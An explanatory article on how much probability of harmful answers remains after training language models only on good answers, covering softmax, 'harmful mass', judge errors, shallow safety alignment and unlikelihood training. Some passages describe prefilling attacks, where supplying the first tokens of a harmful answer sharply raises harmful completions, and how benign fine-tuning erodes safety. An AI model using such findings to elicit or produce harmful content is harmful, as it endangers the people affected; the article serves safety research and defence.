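# Residual Probability of Harmful Completions after Positive-Only Fine-Tuning

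## What are harmful mass and positive-only fine-tuning?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, and then train it further to answer questions usefully and turn down requests for dangerous help. In the simplest version of this further training, called positive-only fine-tuning, the developer collects only good answers and raises the probability that the model gives them. Some probability of a harmful answer can remain afterward. This probability may be so small that thousands of test runs produce no harmful answers, but deployed models process billions of queries a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

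### How a model produces an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the network computes one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers, including negative ones. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

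$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, gives an example with four tokens whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Their exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to about 19.13, so the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The last token gets nearly 2% despite its negative logit. An exponential is always positive, so softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero (except through rounding in the computer), however far training lowers its logit.

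To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text, computes a fresh set of probabilities and picks again, until it produces a special end-of-sequence token or hits a length limit. The whole text it generates in reply to a prompt is a completion. Writing $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the completion, the probability of $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

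$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Products like this shrink fast. A 200-token answer in which every token had probability 0.9 has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, even though it may be a typical answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal also count about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible sequences of just 20 tokens. So the total probability of all the harmful texts the model could produce is usually more useful than the probability of any one of them.

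The completion also depends on how the next token is picked, which is set outside the trained network. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same completion. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, note that the resulting text tends to be generic and repetitive, which is why most systems instead sample each token at random according to its probability. The software can adjust these probabilities by dividing every logit by a parameter $T$, called temperature, before applying softmax. In the four-token case above, $T = 0.5$ raises the top token's probability from 0.637 to 0.869 and lowers the bottom token's from 0.019 to 0.001, while $T = 2$ changes them to 0.453 and 0.079. Division by zero is undefined, so software that offers "temperature 0" generally uses greedy decoding for that setting.

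Two further settings do produce exact zeros. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both delete all other tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The model still assigns the deleted tokens positive probability, so they can be sampled again if someone loosens or removes the cutoff.

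### Training on good answers only

Jurafsky and Martin divide the making of a chatbot into three stages: pretraining on raw text, supervised fine-tuning (also known as instruction tuning), and preference alignment. The first two use the same loss, meaning the same number for training to reduce. It is the cross-entropy loss, and for a single token it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. In their running example the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. If the training text continues with "all", the loss is 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53, and training has more to correct. Adding up the token losses over a whole completion gives

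$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

so lowering the loss on a good completion and raising its probability are one and the same thing.

Supervised fine-tuning applies this loss to prompts paired with good answers. According to Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually mask the prompt so that only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, and the model learns to answer questions rather than predict them. Developers also use smaller batches than in pretraining and a learning rate one to two orders of magnitude lower, so each update changes the weights less.

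The good answers may come from people. No Robots, a dataset of about 10,000 human-written demonstrations, was state of the art soon after ChatGPT came out, though Lambert reports that large machine-generated datasets now work better on most tasks. For safety, the most important demonstrations are written refusals, which pair a harmful request with a reply that declines it. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate a preference dataset with a request for help with embezzlement and two replies, a refusal marked "accepted" and a compliant answer marked "rejected". A positive-only dataset built from the same record would contain the request and the refusal but leave out the compliant answer.

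Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on its own best completions. The developer samples a batch of completions for each prompt, scores them with a reward model (a second model trained to rate answers), and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring ones. Lambert writes that successful implementations sample 10 to 30 or more completions per prompt, commonly at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0. "Rejection" here means only that a completion is left out of the training set. A rejected completion never enters the loss, even if the reward model gave it the worst score in the batch.

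How the developer selects completions for training can also affect safety. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four completions each. Selecting the best completion for each prompt keeps one per prompt, but selecting the best five overall keeps two for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best completion scored only 0.6. The second method can therefore exclude the prompts the model handles worst from training, which is a problem if those are the dangerous ones.

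Other methods do use bad examples. Unlikelihood training and gradient ascent directly lower the probability of text the developer has marked as unwanted. Preference losses raise the probability of a preferred completion relative to a rejected one for the same prompt. Reinforcement learning scores completions the model has just generated, then makes high-scoring ones more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

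### Harmful mass

Fix a prompt $x$ and a decoding setting. The harmful mass of the prompt is the total probability of all the completions that a judge labels harmful:

$$H(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge labels } y \text{ harmful}]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the judge, usually a classifier or another language model, decides that the completion is harmful, and 0 otherwise. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call harmful mass "query-risk". Jones and colleagues define an "elicitation probability" in the same way for any behaviour. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, define the total probability of complete responses that satisfy a given property. If that property is harmlessness, harmful mass is one minus this probability.

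To see how the sum works, suppose a model has only four possible completions to a request for dangerous content. It opens with a refusal (probability 0.99) or with agreement (0.01), and then either gives the content or doesn't.

| Completion | Probability at temperature 1 | Judge's label |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, then offers safe advice | 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.98901 | harmless |
| Refuses, then gives the dangerous content anyway | 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 | harmful |
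| Agrees, then gives the dangerous content | 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.00600 | harmful |
| Agrees, then writes nothing dangerous | 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.00400 | harmless |

The harmful mass is 0.00099 + 0.00600 = 0.00699, or about one answer in 143. An answer's opening alone doesn't determine whether the answer is harmful, because some answers give harmful content after first refusing, and others agree but never provide any.

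With the same weights, the harmful mass changes with the decoding setting. Under greedy decoding, the model always produces the first completion, so the harmful mass is zero. At temperature 0.5, which squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them, it is about 0.00007, a hundred times smaller than at temperature 1. At temperature 2, it is about 0.078. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$ makes it exactly zero, because the safe option's probability exceeds 0.95 at each step. A measurement of harmful mass is therefore incomplete without the decoding setting.

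The positive-only loss depends on the probability of the demonstrated completion, not on how much of the remaining probability is on harmful completions. If the developer trains on the first completion in the table, the loss is $-\log 0.98901$, about 0.011. A second model that also gives the first completion 0.98901 but puts all the remaining 0.01099 on the fourth has the same loss on that demonstration, even though its harmful mass is zero.

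### What the judge contributes

Harmfulness has no complete formal definition, so every measurement needs a judge, and Wadhwa and colleagues state that their results hold only relative to the one chosen. Even with a good judge, the result can still depend on the cut-off for counting a completion as harmful. Angell and colleagues use a judge built for StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. It gives each completion one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they count scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same model's measured harmfulness would have been the same or higher.

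Judges also make mistakes, and when harm is rare, it matters which kind they make. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that take audio, compares a language-model judge with human annotators on 500 responses. They disagreed on 46. The judge flagged 43 responses that people considered safe and missed only 3 that people considered unsafe. All 43 false alarms were clear refusals followed by harmless material on the same subject, such as prevention advice.

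The completion in the first row of the table holds nearly all the probability. If a judge wrongly flagged one in a hundred such answers as harmful, the measured harmful mass would rise from 0.7% to 1.7%, and most of it would come from these errors. Such errors matter little for testing whether a safeguard helps at all, but they are a serious problem for distinguishing a harmful mass of one in ten thousand from zero.

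Overall agreement figures can hide this. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched human labels well on whether a response gave usable harmful content, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A second model judge agreed with it on 95.2% of 250 responses. The two judges flagged 21 and 19 responses, but these figures imply that they flagged the same response only 14 times and disagreed on 12 others. Judges' accuracy also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges are better at spotting explicit harm such as violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance.

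### Rare prompts and rare answers

Harmful mass is defined for a single prompt. Its average over all the prompts a service receives is the overall rate of harmful answers. A low overall rate can arise in two different ways. A service where one prompt in a million has a harmful mass of 1 and all the others have 0 gives one harmful answer per million queries on average, and so does a service where every prompt has a harmful mass of one in a million.

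A tester would have to look for the harm differently in each service. The first is an example of input rarity. A single run of the right prompt reproduces the harm, and rerunning any other prompt never will. The second is an example of output rarity. The tester needs no special prompt, because repeated sampling from any prompt would eventually show the harm. Greedy decoding would never show it, because under greedy decoding a prompt's harmful mass can only be 0 or 1, and in this service it would be 0 for every prompt.

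Rare behaviour can come from an unusual prompt or from the model's own randomness, and researchers have studied both. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) run small models at temperature 0 on random prompts and estimate how often a model outputs a chosen token, for tokens whose true probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also use greedy decoding, so only the prompts are random, and look for runaway length and repetition. Angell and colleagues instead hold the query fixed and study how often the model's randomness leads to harm. For some queries, they needed 10,000 samples or more before a harmful answer appeared.

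Real models mix the two, and Jones and colleagues have a measure for each. The first is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, which identifies queries that routinely elicit the behaviour. The second is the chance of at least one bad output across many queries, where small probabilities add up. Positive-only fine-tuning raises the question of output rarity most directly. The developer already has the prompt, often a plain harmful request, and has trained the model to refuse it. The model nearly always refuses, but softmax gives every other completion to that prompt a nonzero probability.

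## What happens to harmful completions when a model is trained only on good ones?

The probabilities of all completions to a prompt sum to 1, so raising the probability of a good one must lower the probability of others. Harmful completions usually become less likely, but their probability falls more slowly as it gets smaller, and the training loss barely reflects how much remains. A network also computes every answer from the same weights, so training on one answer changes the probability of similar answers, and sometimes raises it.

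### How the push on harmful text fades

Take a single position in a demonstrated completion. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss there with respect to the logit $z_i$ of any token is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all the others. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, picture this gradient as an arrow between the model's current prediction and the desired one. If training could adjust the logits directly, a step with learning rate $\eta$ would raise the demonstrated token's logit by $\eta(1 - p)$, where $p$ is that token's probability, and lower every other logit by $\eta p_i$. A token with probability 0.2 would get a downward push 200 times as strong as a token with probability 0.001.

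Here is one such step, with a learning rate of 1, on the four-token example from the previous section. The demonstrated token was already the most likely one.

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 0.637 | +0.363 | 0.749 |
| Second | 0.202 | −0.202 | 0.135 |
| Third | 0.142 | −0.142 | 0.101 |
| Fourth | 0.019 | −0.019 | 0.015 |

The second token lost a third of its probability and the fourth lost a fifth. The push on the fourth token's own logit would have cut its probability by only about 2%. Nearly all of its loss came from the rise of the demonstrated token, which takes up a larger share of the total probability. That rise is proportional to $1 - p$, so it also fades as the demonstrated token becomes nearly certain.

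A two-outcome model shows how slow the process becomes. Suppose a prompt has only two possible completions, one good and one harmful, each with its own logit, and the developer trains on the good one. The harmful mass is $m$ and the loss is $-\ln(1-m)$. The good logit rises at rate $m$ and the harmful logit falls at rate $m$, so the gap between them grows at rate $2m$. In the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, this gives

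$$\frac{dm}{dt} = -2m^2(1-m)$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. Starting from a harmful mass of $m_0$, the solution is

$$2t = \frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{m_0} + \ln\frac{1-m}{m} - \ln\frac{1-m_0}{m_0}$$

When $m$ is small, the $1/m$ term is much larger than the others, so $m$ is roughly $1/(2t)$. To go from 10% to 0.01%, the first two terms contribute 10,000 − 10 = 9,990 and the logarithms add about 7, so $t$ is half of 9,997, or just under 5,000. Other targets from the same starting point show the pattern:

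| Harmful mass, starting from 10% | $t$ needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 46 |
| 0.1% | 497 |
| 0.01% | about 5,000 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 500,000 |

Each tenfold reduction in the harmful mass takes about ten times as much training as the one before it. The decline is slower still when there are several good answers. If the data contain $K$ equally common good completions, and the model already divides its harmless probability evenly among them, each good logit rises at only $m/K$ while the harmful one still falls at $m$. The harmful mass then shrinks roughly as $1/((1+1/K)t)$. With many good answers this approaches $1/t$, and reaching 0.01% takes nearly twice as long as with one.

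*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) notes that the loss on a preferred answer approaches zero only as that answer's probability approaches one, so a model at the ideal optimum gives no probability to any other answer. This is consistent with the two-outcome model, in which $m$ tends to zero, but $m$ would reach zero only after infinite training, and developers stop after a few passes through the data. The ideal also assumes that each prompt has one correct answer. If a prompt has several, even a perfect model has a loss above zero.

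The two-outcome model is much simpler than a real network. It has one prompt and one decision, and it has no generalisation because its two logits can move without affecting anything else. In a real network, thousands of other examples move the same weights, so a $t$ of 5,000 does not correspond to a particular number of real training steps. The optimiser Adam also rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient, which can partly offset the shrinking gradient. If the gap between the two logits grew at a constant rate, the harmful mass would fall exponentially. The model does isolate one property of the cross-entropy loss itself, that a rare harmful completion contributes very little to the gradient that would remove it.

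### Why the loss curve hides what is left

Developers watch the loss during training, and it is natural to hope that a low enough loss would rule out harm. The mathematics supports this in principle. For a given prompt, let $D$ be the distribution of demonstrated completions and $p$ the model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly $p$ fits $D$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(D, p) = \sum_y D(y) \ln \frac{D(y)}{p(y)}$$

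It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit, when the logarithm is natural, is the nat.

Now sort all completions into two bins, harmful and harmless. By a standard result called the data-processing inequality, which *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) uses in a different setting, applying the same function to both distributions can never increase the KL divergence between them. Sorting into bins is such a function. If the demonstrations contain no harm, the data put probability 0 in the harmful bin and 1 in the harmless bin, while the model puts in $m$ and $1-m$. The divergence between the binned distributions is $\ln(1/(1-m))$, so

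$$\mathrm{KL}(D, p) \ge -\ln(1-m)$$

A harmful mass of 10% therefore means a divergence of at least 0.105 nats, 1% means at least 0.0101, and 0.01% means at least 0.0001. The divergence equals this minimum when the model has the relative probabilities of all the harmless completions right. Conversely, a developer who knew that the divergence was below 0.0001 nats could be sure that the harmful mass was below 0.01%.

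A loss curve does not show the divergence, however, because the average loss is the sum of the divergence and the entropy of the data (*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, 2026), and the entropy is large and unknown. The entropy reflects the many ways of wording a good answer, and training cannot remove it. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives losses for GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, on 100 answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of paired answers in which people marked the one they preferred. After the first epoch (one pass through the data) of training with a preference loss, the average loss on a preferred answer was 247 nats. A harmful mass of 0.01% could account for about 0.0001 nats of that, or one part in 2.5 million. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, supervised fine-tuning lowered the loss on preferred answers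 from about 130 nats to about 90, an improvement about 400,000 times as large as 0.0001 nats.

Sampling noise adds to the difficulty. If the loss had a standard deviation of 50 nats across test completions (an illustrative figure), reducing the standard error of the average to 0.0001 nats would take 250 billion completions. Comparing two versions of a model on the same completions cancels much of this noise, but the two versions will also differ in many ways unrelated to harm.

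Good answers that the model has not learned can also account for much of the loss. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) calls this the problem of missing mass. Even a learner that generalises well will fail to cover some responses in the data, and each can add a great deal to the divergence. A model that gives very little probability to unusual but safe answers could therefore have a higher loss than one that puts more probability on harmful ones.

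The KL divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a completion in the data, but probability on completions absent from the data raises the divergence only by leaving less for those in the data. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) connects this asymmetry to the breadth of what models can write. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, is a smooth function, so it cannot give probability to all the training texts without also giving some to unseen texts near them. Whether any of those unseen texts are harmful depends on the model and the prompt.

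Small errors at each token also add up over a long completion. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* uses an earlier theoretical result to show that, in the worst case, even a small cross-entropy gives little control over what a model generates. For example, an average divergence of 0.0005 nats per token would be an extremely good fit, but over 200 tokens it adds up to 0.1 nats, and the bound above then allows any harmful mass from zero to 9.5%.

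### What comes after a harmful opening

So far we have treated a completion as a single choice, but a model writes token by token. In the four-completion example from the previous section, the model agreed to a dangerous request with probability 0.01 and, after agreeing, gave the dangerous content with probability 0.6. If we train this model on refusals until it agrees only once in 10,000 times, the probability that it agrees and then gives the dangerous content falls from 0.006 to 0.00006. But the loss does not include the 0.6, because no refusal in the training data contains the text that would follow agreement. Unless training on refusals happens to generalise to that situation, the model will still give the dangerous content with probability 0.6 whenever it agrees.

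Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in released chat models and named it shallow safety alignment. They used a model with its safeguards removed to write harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. At each token of those answers, they measured how far a chat model's predictions differed from those of the base model, the version before safety training. For both the Llama-2 and Gemma models, the difference was much larger at the first few tokens than later, so safety training had changed how the model starts an answer but left its predictions for the rest of a harmful answer largely unchanged.

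Two further experiments support this reading. In the first, Qi and colleagues supplied the opening words of a refusal to base models. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without this opening, but only 2.1% when its answer had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining had already taught both models how to continue a refusal, so safety training could produce safe-looking behaviour just by making refusal openings likely. In the second experiment, they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version, which had given no harmful answers to these instructions without them. It gave harmful answers in 42.1% of cases with five tokens supplied and 57.0% with 40.

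Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to how people write training data. A human annotator answering a dangerous request writes a refusal from the first word, since it would seem strange to begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. They think reinforcement learning has a similar limitation, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely generates a harmful opening that the training could penalise. Since these models went through reinforcement learning too, the results describe conventional safety training in general and do not isolate its positive-only part.

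Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive part of the effect from the gradient. Once an answer has begun "I cannot", the base model already predicts much of what comes next. Where the probability $p$ of the correct next token is close to 1, the gradient $p_i - y_i$ is close to zero for every token, so the model learns almost nothing from the later words of a refusal. They prove that if the base model gives each later token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the gradient of its predictions there is at most proportional to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ at the start of training. Their measurements support a weaker version of this claim. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rises sharply after the first few positions, but they describe values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary prose, and at 0.5 the gradient is far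 from zero. Much of the remaining gradient probably trains the model to prefer one wording of a refusal over another, which would do little for safety, but the theorem does not show this.

Young (2026) proves a related result in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* for reinforcement learning, where training minimises the expected harm of the model's own completions and a KL term keeps the model close to its base version. If the first $k$ tokens settle whether a completion will be harmful, every later position contributes zero to the gradient of expected harm, because no choice of token there can change the outcome. This is a strong assumption, since some real answers refuse and then give harmful content anyway. Young also shows that when later tokens matter a little, the gradient at a position is smaller the less of the variation in harm that position determines.

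Later measurements suggest that safety training has less effect further into a response, but still some. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found a KL divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at later ones. They also counted the tokens to which the base model gives more probability than the chat model, and treated these as signs of unfinished safety training. The count is weak evidence by itself, because any two different probability distributions must each favour some tokens, and most of the tokens counted were punctuation, formatting and common words. A more informative result came from penalising these tokens during generation, which reduced the rate of harmful answers after a four-token harmful opening from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on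 most tests of general ability.

Positive-only training can fix much of the prefix problem if the data include the missing situations. Qi and colleagues built 256 "recovery examples", each of which pairs a harmful request with the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The loss covers only the refusal:

$$L = -\log p(\text{refusal} \mid \text{request}, \text{first } k \text{ tokens of a harmful answer})$$

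They set $k$ to zero half of the time, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise drew it at random between 1 and 100. The harmful tokens are only context, and nothing in the loss directly lowers their probability, so this is still positive-only fine-tuning. They also mixed in ordinary instructions, paired with the model's original answers, to preserve its usefulness.

| Test on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful before | Harmful after |
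|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings, same 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, second set of instructions | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The first two rows test the model on the kind of text it had just trained on, so large improvements are unsurprising. The last two bear more directly on harmful mass, because nobody supplies an opening and the harm comes from random sampling at various temperatures and cut-offs. In the four-completion example, teaching the model to back out after agreeing might lower the 0.6 to 0.03. That would cut the harm that comes through agreement by a factor of 20, even if the model still agreed once in 100 times. In this case, the training only slightly reduced the model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

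Young's analysis gives a formula for what this kind of training can achieve under reinforcement learning. The analysis adds a penalty whenever the model fails to start backing out of a harmful text. Once the harm is settled, this penalty adds a fixed amount $\beta$ to the log-odds of backing out. If the base model would back out with probability 0.01, a $\beta$ of 3 raises this to about 0.17. The same $\beta$ raises the probability much less if the base model almost never backs out.

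Other research suggests that models have the information they would need to stop partway through a harmful response. *Any-Depth Alignment*, which presents a defence that works during generation, reports that protection collapses once a harmful continuation is under way. Yet when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn into the middle of such a text, the model's internal state at those tokens clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and did so better as the text grew longer. The state at the generated words gave a much weaker signal. The training procedure also affects how far into a response protection extends. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), arranging preference training in stages raised the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 with a standard preference loss to 9.0, on average across three models.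 Current models are still usually described as having shallow protection. *ShallowDefend* (2026) calls this a known property, though it cites Qi and colleagues' 2024 work for the claim.

### Do unwanted answers become less likely?

Training a real network on good answers can raise the probability of bad ones, although the two-outcome model predicts that it always lowers it. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained OPT-350M, a small model with 350 million parameters, on only the preferred answers in HH-RLHF and tracked the probability of the rejected ones. The probabilities of preferred and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the preferred ones. The experiment was a pilot to motivate a new loss that also penalizes rejected answers.

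Hong and colleagues' explanation, that cross-entropy has no direct penalty for tokens other than the correct one, is incomplete. The loss has no separate term for those tokens, but its gradient lowers each one's logit by $\eta p_i$ at every position of a training answer. The positions in a rejected answer have different text before them, so the effect there depends on how the weight changes carry over. The two-outcome model leaves this out.

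Ren and Sutherland explain this carry-over by approximating the effect of one training step on the log-probability of another answer as a product of three factors. The first is the gradient $p_i - y_i$ on the training answer. The second measures how similar the two texts are to the network, meaning how much changing the weights for one also changes the logits for the other. The third converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability, accounting for the fact that probabilities sum to 1. Training on an answer therefore raises the probability of similar texts and lowers that of everything else. In their example, training a network that recognises handwritten digits on a 4 also raises the probability it gives to "4" when shown a 9, because the two digits look alike.

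They then tested the account on language models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 preferred answers and, every 25 updates, measured the probabilities of several kinds of text on 500 of the prompts:

| Text measured | Change in probability during training |
|---|---|
| The preferred answer itself | Rises throughout |
| The rejected answer to the same prompt | Rises slightly, then falls |
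| Rephrasings of the preferred answer | Rise slightly, then fall |
| Preferred answers to other training prompts | Keep rising, more slowly |
| Random strings of words | Fall throughout |

Early in training, the gradient is large and raises the probability of anything that resembles a good answer, including the rejected one. As the model fits its training answers, the gradient shrinks and the general downward push outweighs this upward pull. This may be why Hong and colleagues saw rejected answers become more likely, if their run covered mainly the early phase, but the two experiments also used different models. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the effect in the fourth row, on answers to other questions, explains some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with material from another. The same effect could also make a model less safe, though Ren and Sutherland did not test this.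 A fine-tuning set usually contains thousands of helpful, detailed answers to innocent questions, and if their influence spreads to dangerous requests, the model would become more likely to answer those helpfully too.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, studied wrong answers that closely resemble right ones. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 6,615 school science questions with their correct answers, then measured the likelihood of various answers to questions it had not trained on. Correct answers became more likely and unrelated text became less likely, but the most plausible wrong answers remained almost as likely as before. The model's accuracy at choosing between the answer options rose only from 60% to 66%.

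Hamdan and Yuret also trained a second copy of the model on wrong answers only, and scored each option by how much more likely it was under the first copy than under the second. This raised accuracy to 81%, and most of the gain came from the first few hundred wrong answers. They conclude that the model already contained most of the scientific knowledge and that positive examples were a poor way to elicit it. The combined system can only rank given options and can't easily write its own answers. The result therefore shows that wrong answers carry useful information, but not whether a single model trained to avoid them would produce fewer.

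None of these three experiments measured the probability of harmful completions. In HH-RLHF, "rejected" means only that an annotator liked another answer better, and Hamdan and Yuret's wrong answers are mistakes about science. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also found that preferred and rejected answers both had high likelihoods after supervised fine-tuning, but the rejected answers it prints include the single word "Female." and a sentence about a man taking a Coke out of a cooler. A good model should give many such answers a fair amount of probability.

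A more basic problem is that these experiments measure the probability of single texts, not the harmful mass, which is the total probability of all harmful completions. If a harmful answer's log-probability rose from −130, a typical value in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, to −120, the answer would become 22,000 times more likely, but its probability would still be below $10^{-52}$. The harmful mass can even move in the opposite direction. Suppose that all harmful completions to a prompt share an opening that always leads to harm. Training lowers the log-probability of this opening by 5 but also makes the model more fluent, which raises the log-probability of each of the next 100 tokens in one harmful answer by 0.1. That answer is now about 150 times more likely, while the harmful mass has fallen by more than 99%.

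The likelihood experiments therefore show that positive-only training does not reliably lower the probability of text it never sees. Measuring how much harm is left requires generating answers and judging them. Qi and colleagues did this after fine-tuning two chat models on harmless tasks with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The share of harmful instructions that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries, 15.4% after database queries and 3.3% after maths problems. The rate for Gemma-1.1-7B-IT started at 1.8% and never exceeded 2.9%. These datasets contained ordinary task data rather than safety demonstrations, so the results don't show what training on refusals would do. They do show that training on good examples of one kind can undo what a model learned about another. When Qi and colleagues changed the loss to keep the first five tokens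 of each answer close to the original model's predictions, the three rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat were 3.2%, 3.2% and 2.0%.

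## How do unlikelihood and gradient ascent push harmful text down, and where does the probability go?

Positive-only fine-tuning lowers the probability of harmful text only as a side effect of raising the probability of other text. A developer who has examples of the harmful text can also train the model against them. Any part of an update that lowers the likelihood of a selected completion is called a negative gradient. The methods below differ mainly in how strong that gradient remains once the completion is rare. The probability it removes goes to other completions, and the model's existing predictions largely determine which ones.

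### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. For an unwanted token $c$ with probability $p_c$, their unlikelihood loss is $-\log(1-p_c)$, which is zero when the token has no probability and grows without limit as $p_c$ approaches 1. They add it, with a weight $\alpha$, to the ordinary loss on the correct token:

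$$L = -\log p_{\text{correct}} - \alpha \log(1 - p_c)$$

With learning rate $\eta$, a step on the second term lowers the unwanted token's logit by $\eta\alpha p_c$ and raises the logit of every other token $i$ by $\eta\alpha p_c \, p_i/(1-p_c)$. The increases sum to $\eta\alpha p_c$, and each is proportional to the token's current probability. The ordinary loss also lowers the unwanted logit by $\eta p_c$, so the two terms together lower it by $\eta(1+\alpha)p_c$.

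The unlikelihood push is $\alpha$ times the token's probability, so it fades as the token becomes rare, just like the push from positive training. The match is exact in the two-outcome model, where the only alternative to the harmful completion is the good one, because $-\ln(1-m)$ is both the unlikelihood loss on the harmful completion and the ordinary loss on the good one. Adding the penalty with $\alpha = 1$ therefore has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Cutting the harmful mass from 10% to 0.01% takes a $t$ of about 2,500 instead of 5,000, but the next tenfold cut still takes ten times as long.

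Unlikelihood training worked well on repetition, which was common. Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text in the ordinary way, and under greedy decoding 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. Penalising words that had already appeared in the context reduced this to 28.3%. They then had the model write continuations and penalised the words in repeated phrases. After 1,500 further updates, half of which used this second penalty, the figure was 5.8%. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose only from 25.64 to 26.72 (lower is better).

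Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended the unlikelihood loss to whole unwanted chatbot replies. They took pairs of sentences labelled as consistent or contradictory, trained the model normally on the consistent pairs and penalised every token of the contradictory replies. On test pairs, the perplexity of contradictory replies rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. The model ranked a neutral reply above a contradictory one 18% of the time before this training and 78% afterwards. Earlier that year, He and Glass had used a related method, negative training, against generic and malicious replies.

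That change in perplexity makes the average ten-token contradiction about ten trillion times less likely. The effect was much smaller in full dialogues, where the perplexity of contradictory replies rose from 35.9 to 63.5, making a ten-token reply about 300 times less likely. Both figures measure the probability of particular sentences, not how often the chatbot contradicted itself when it wrote freely.

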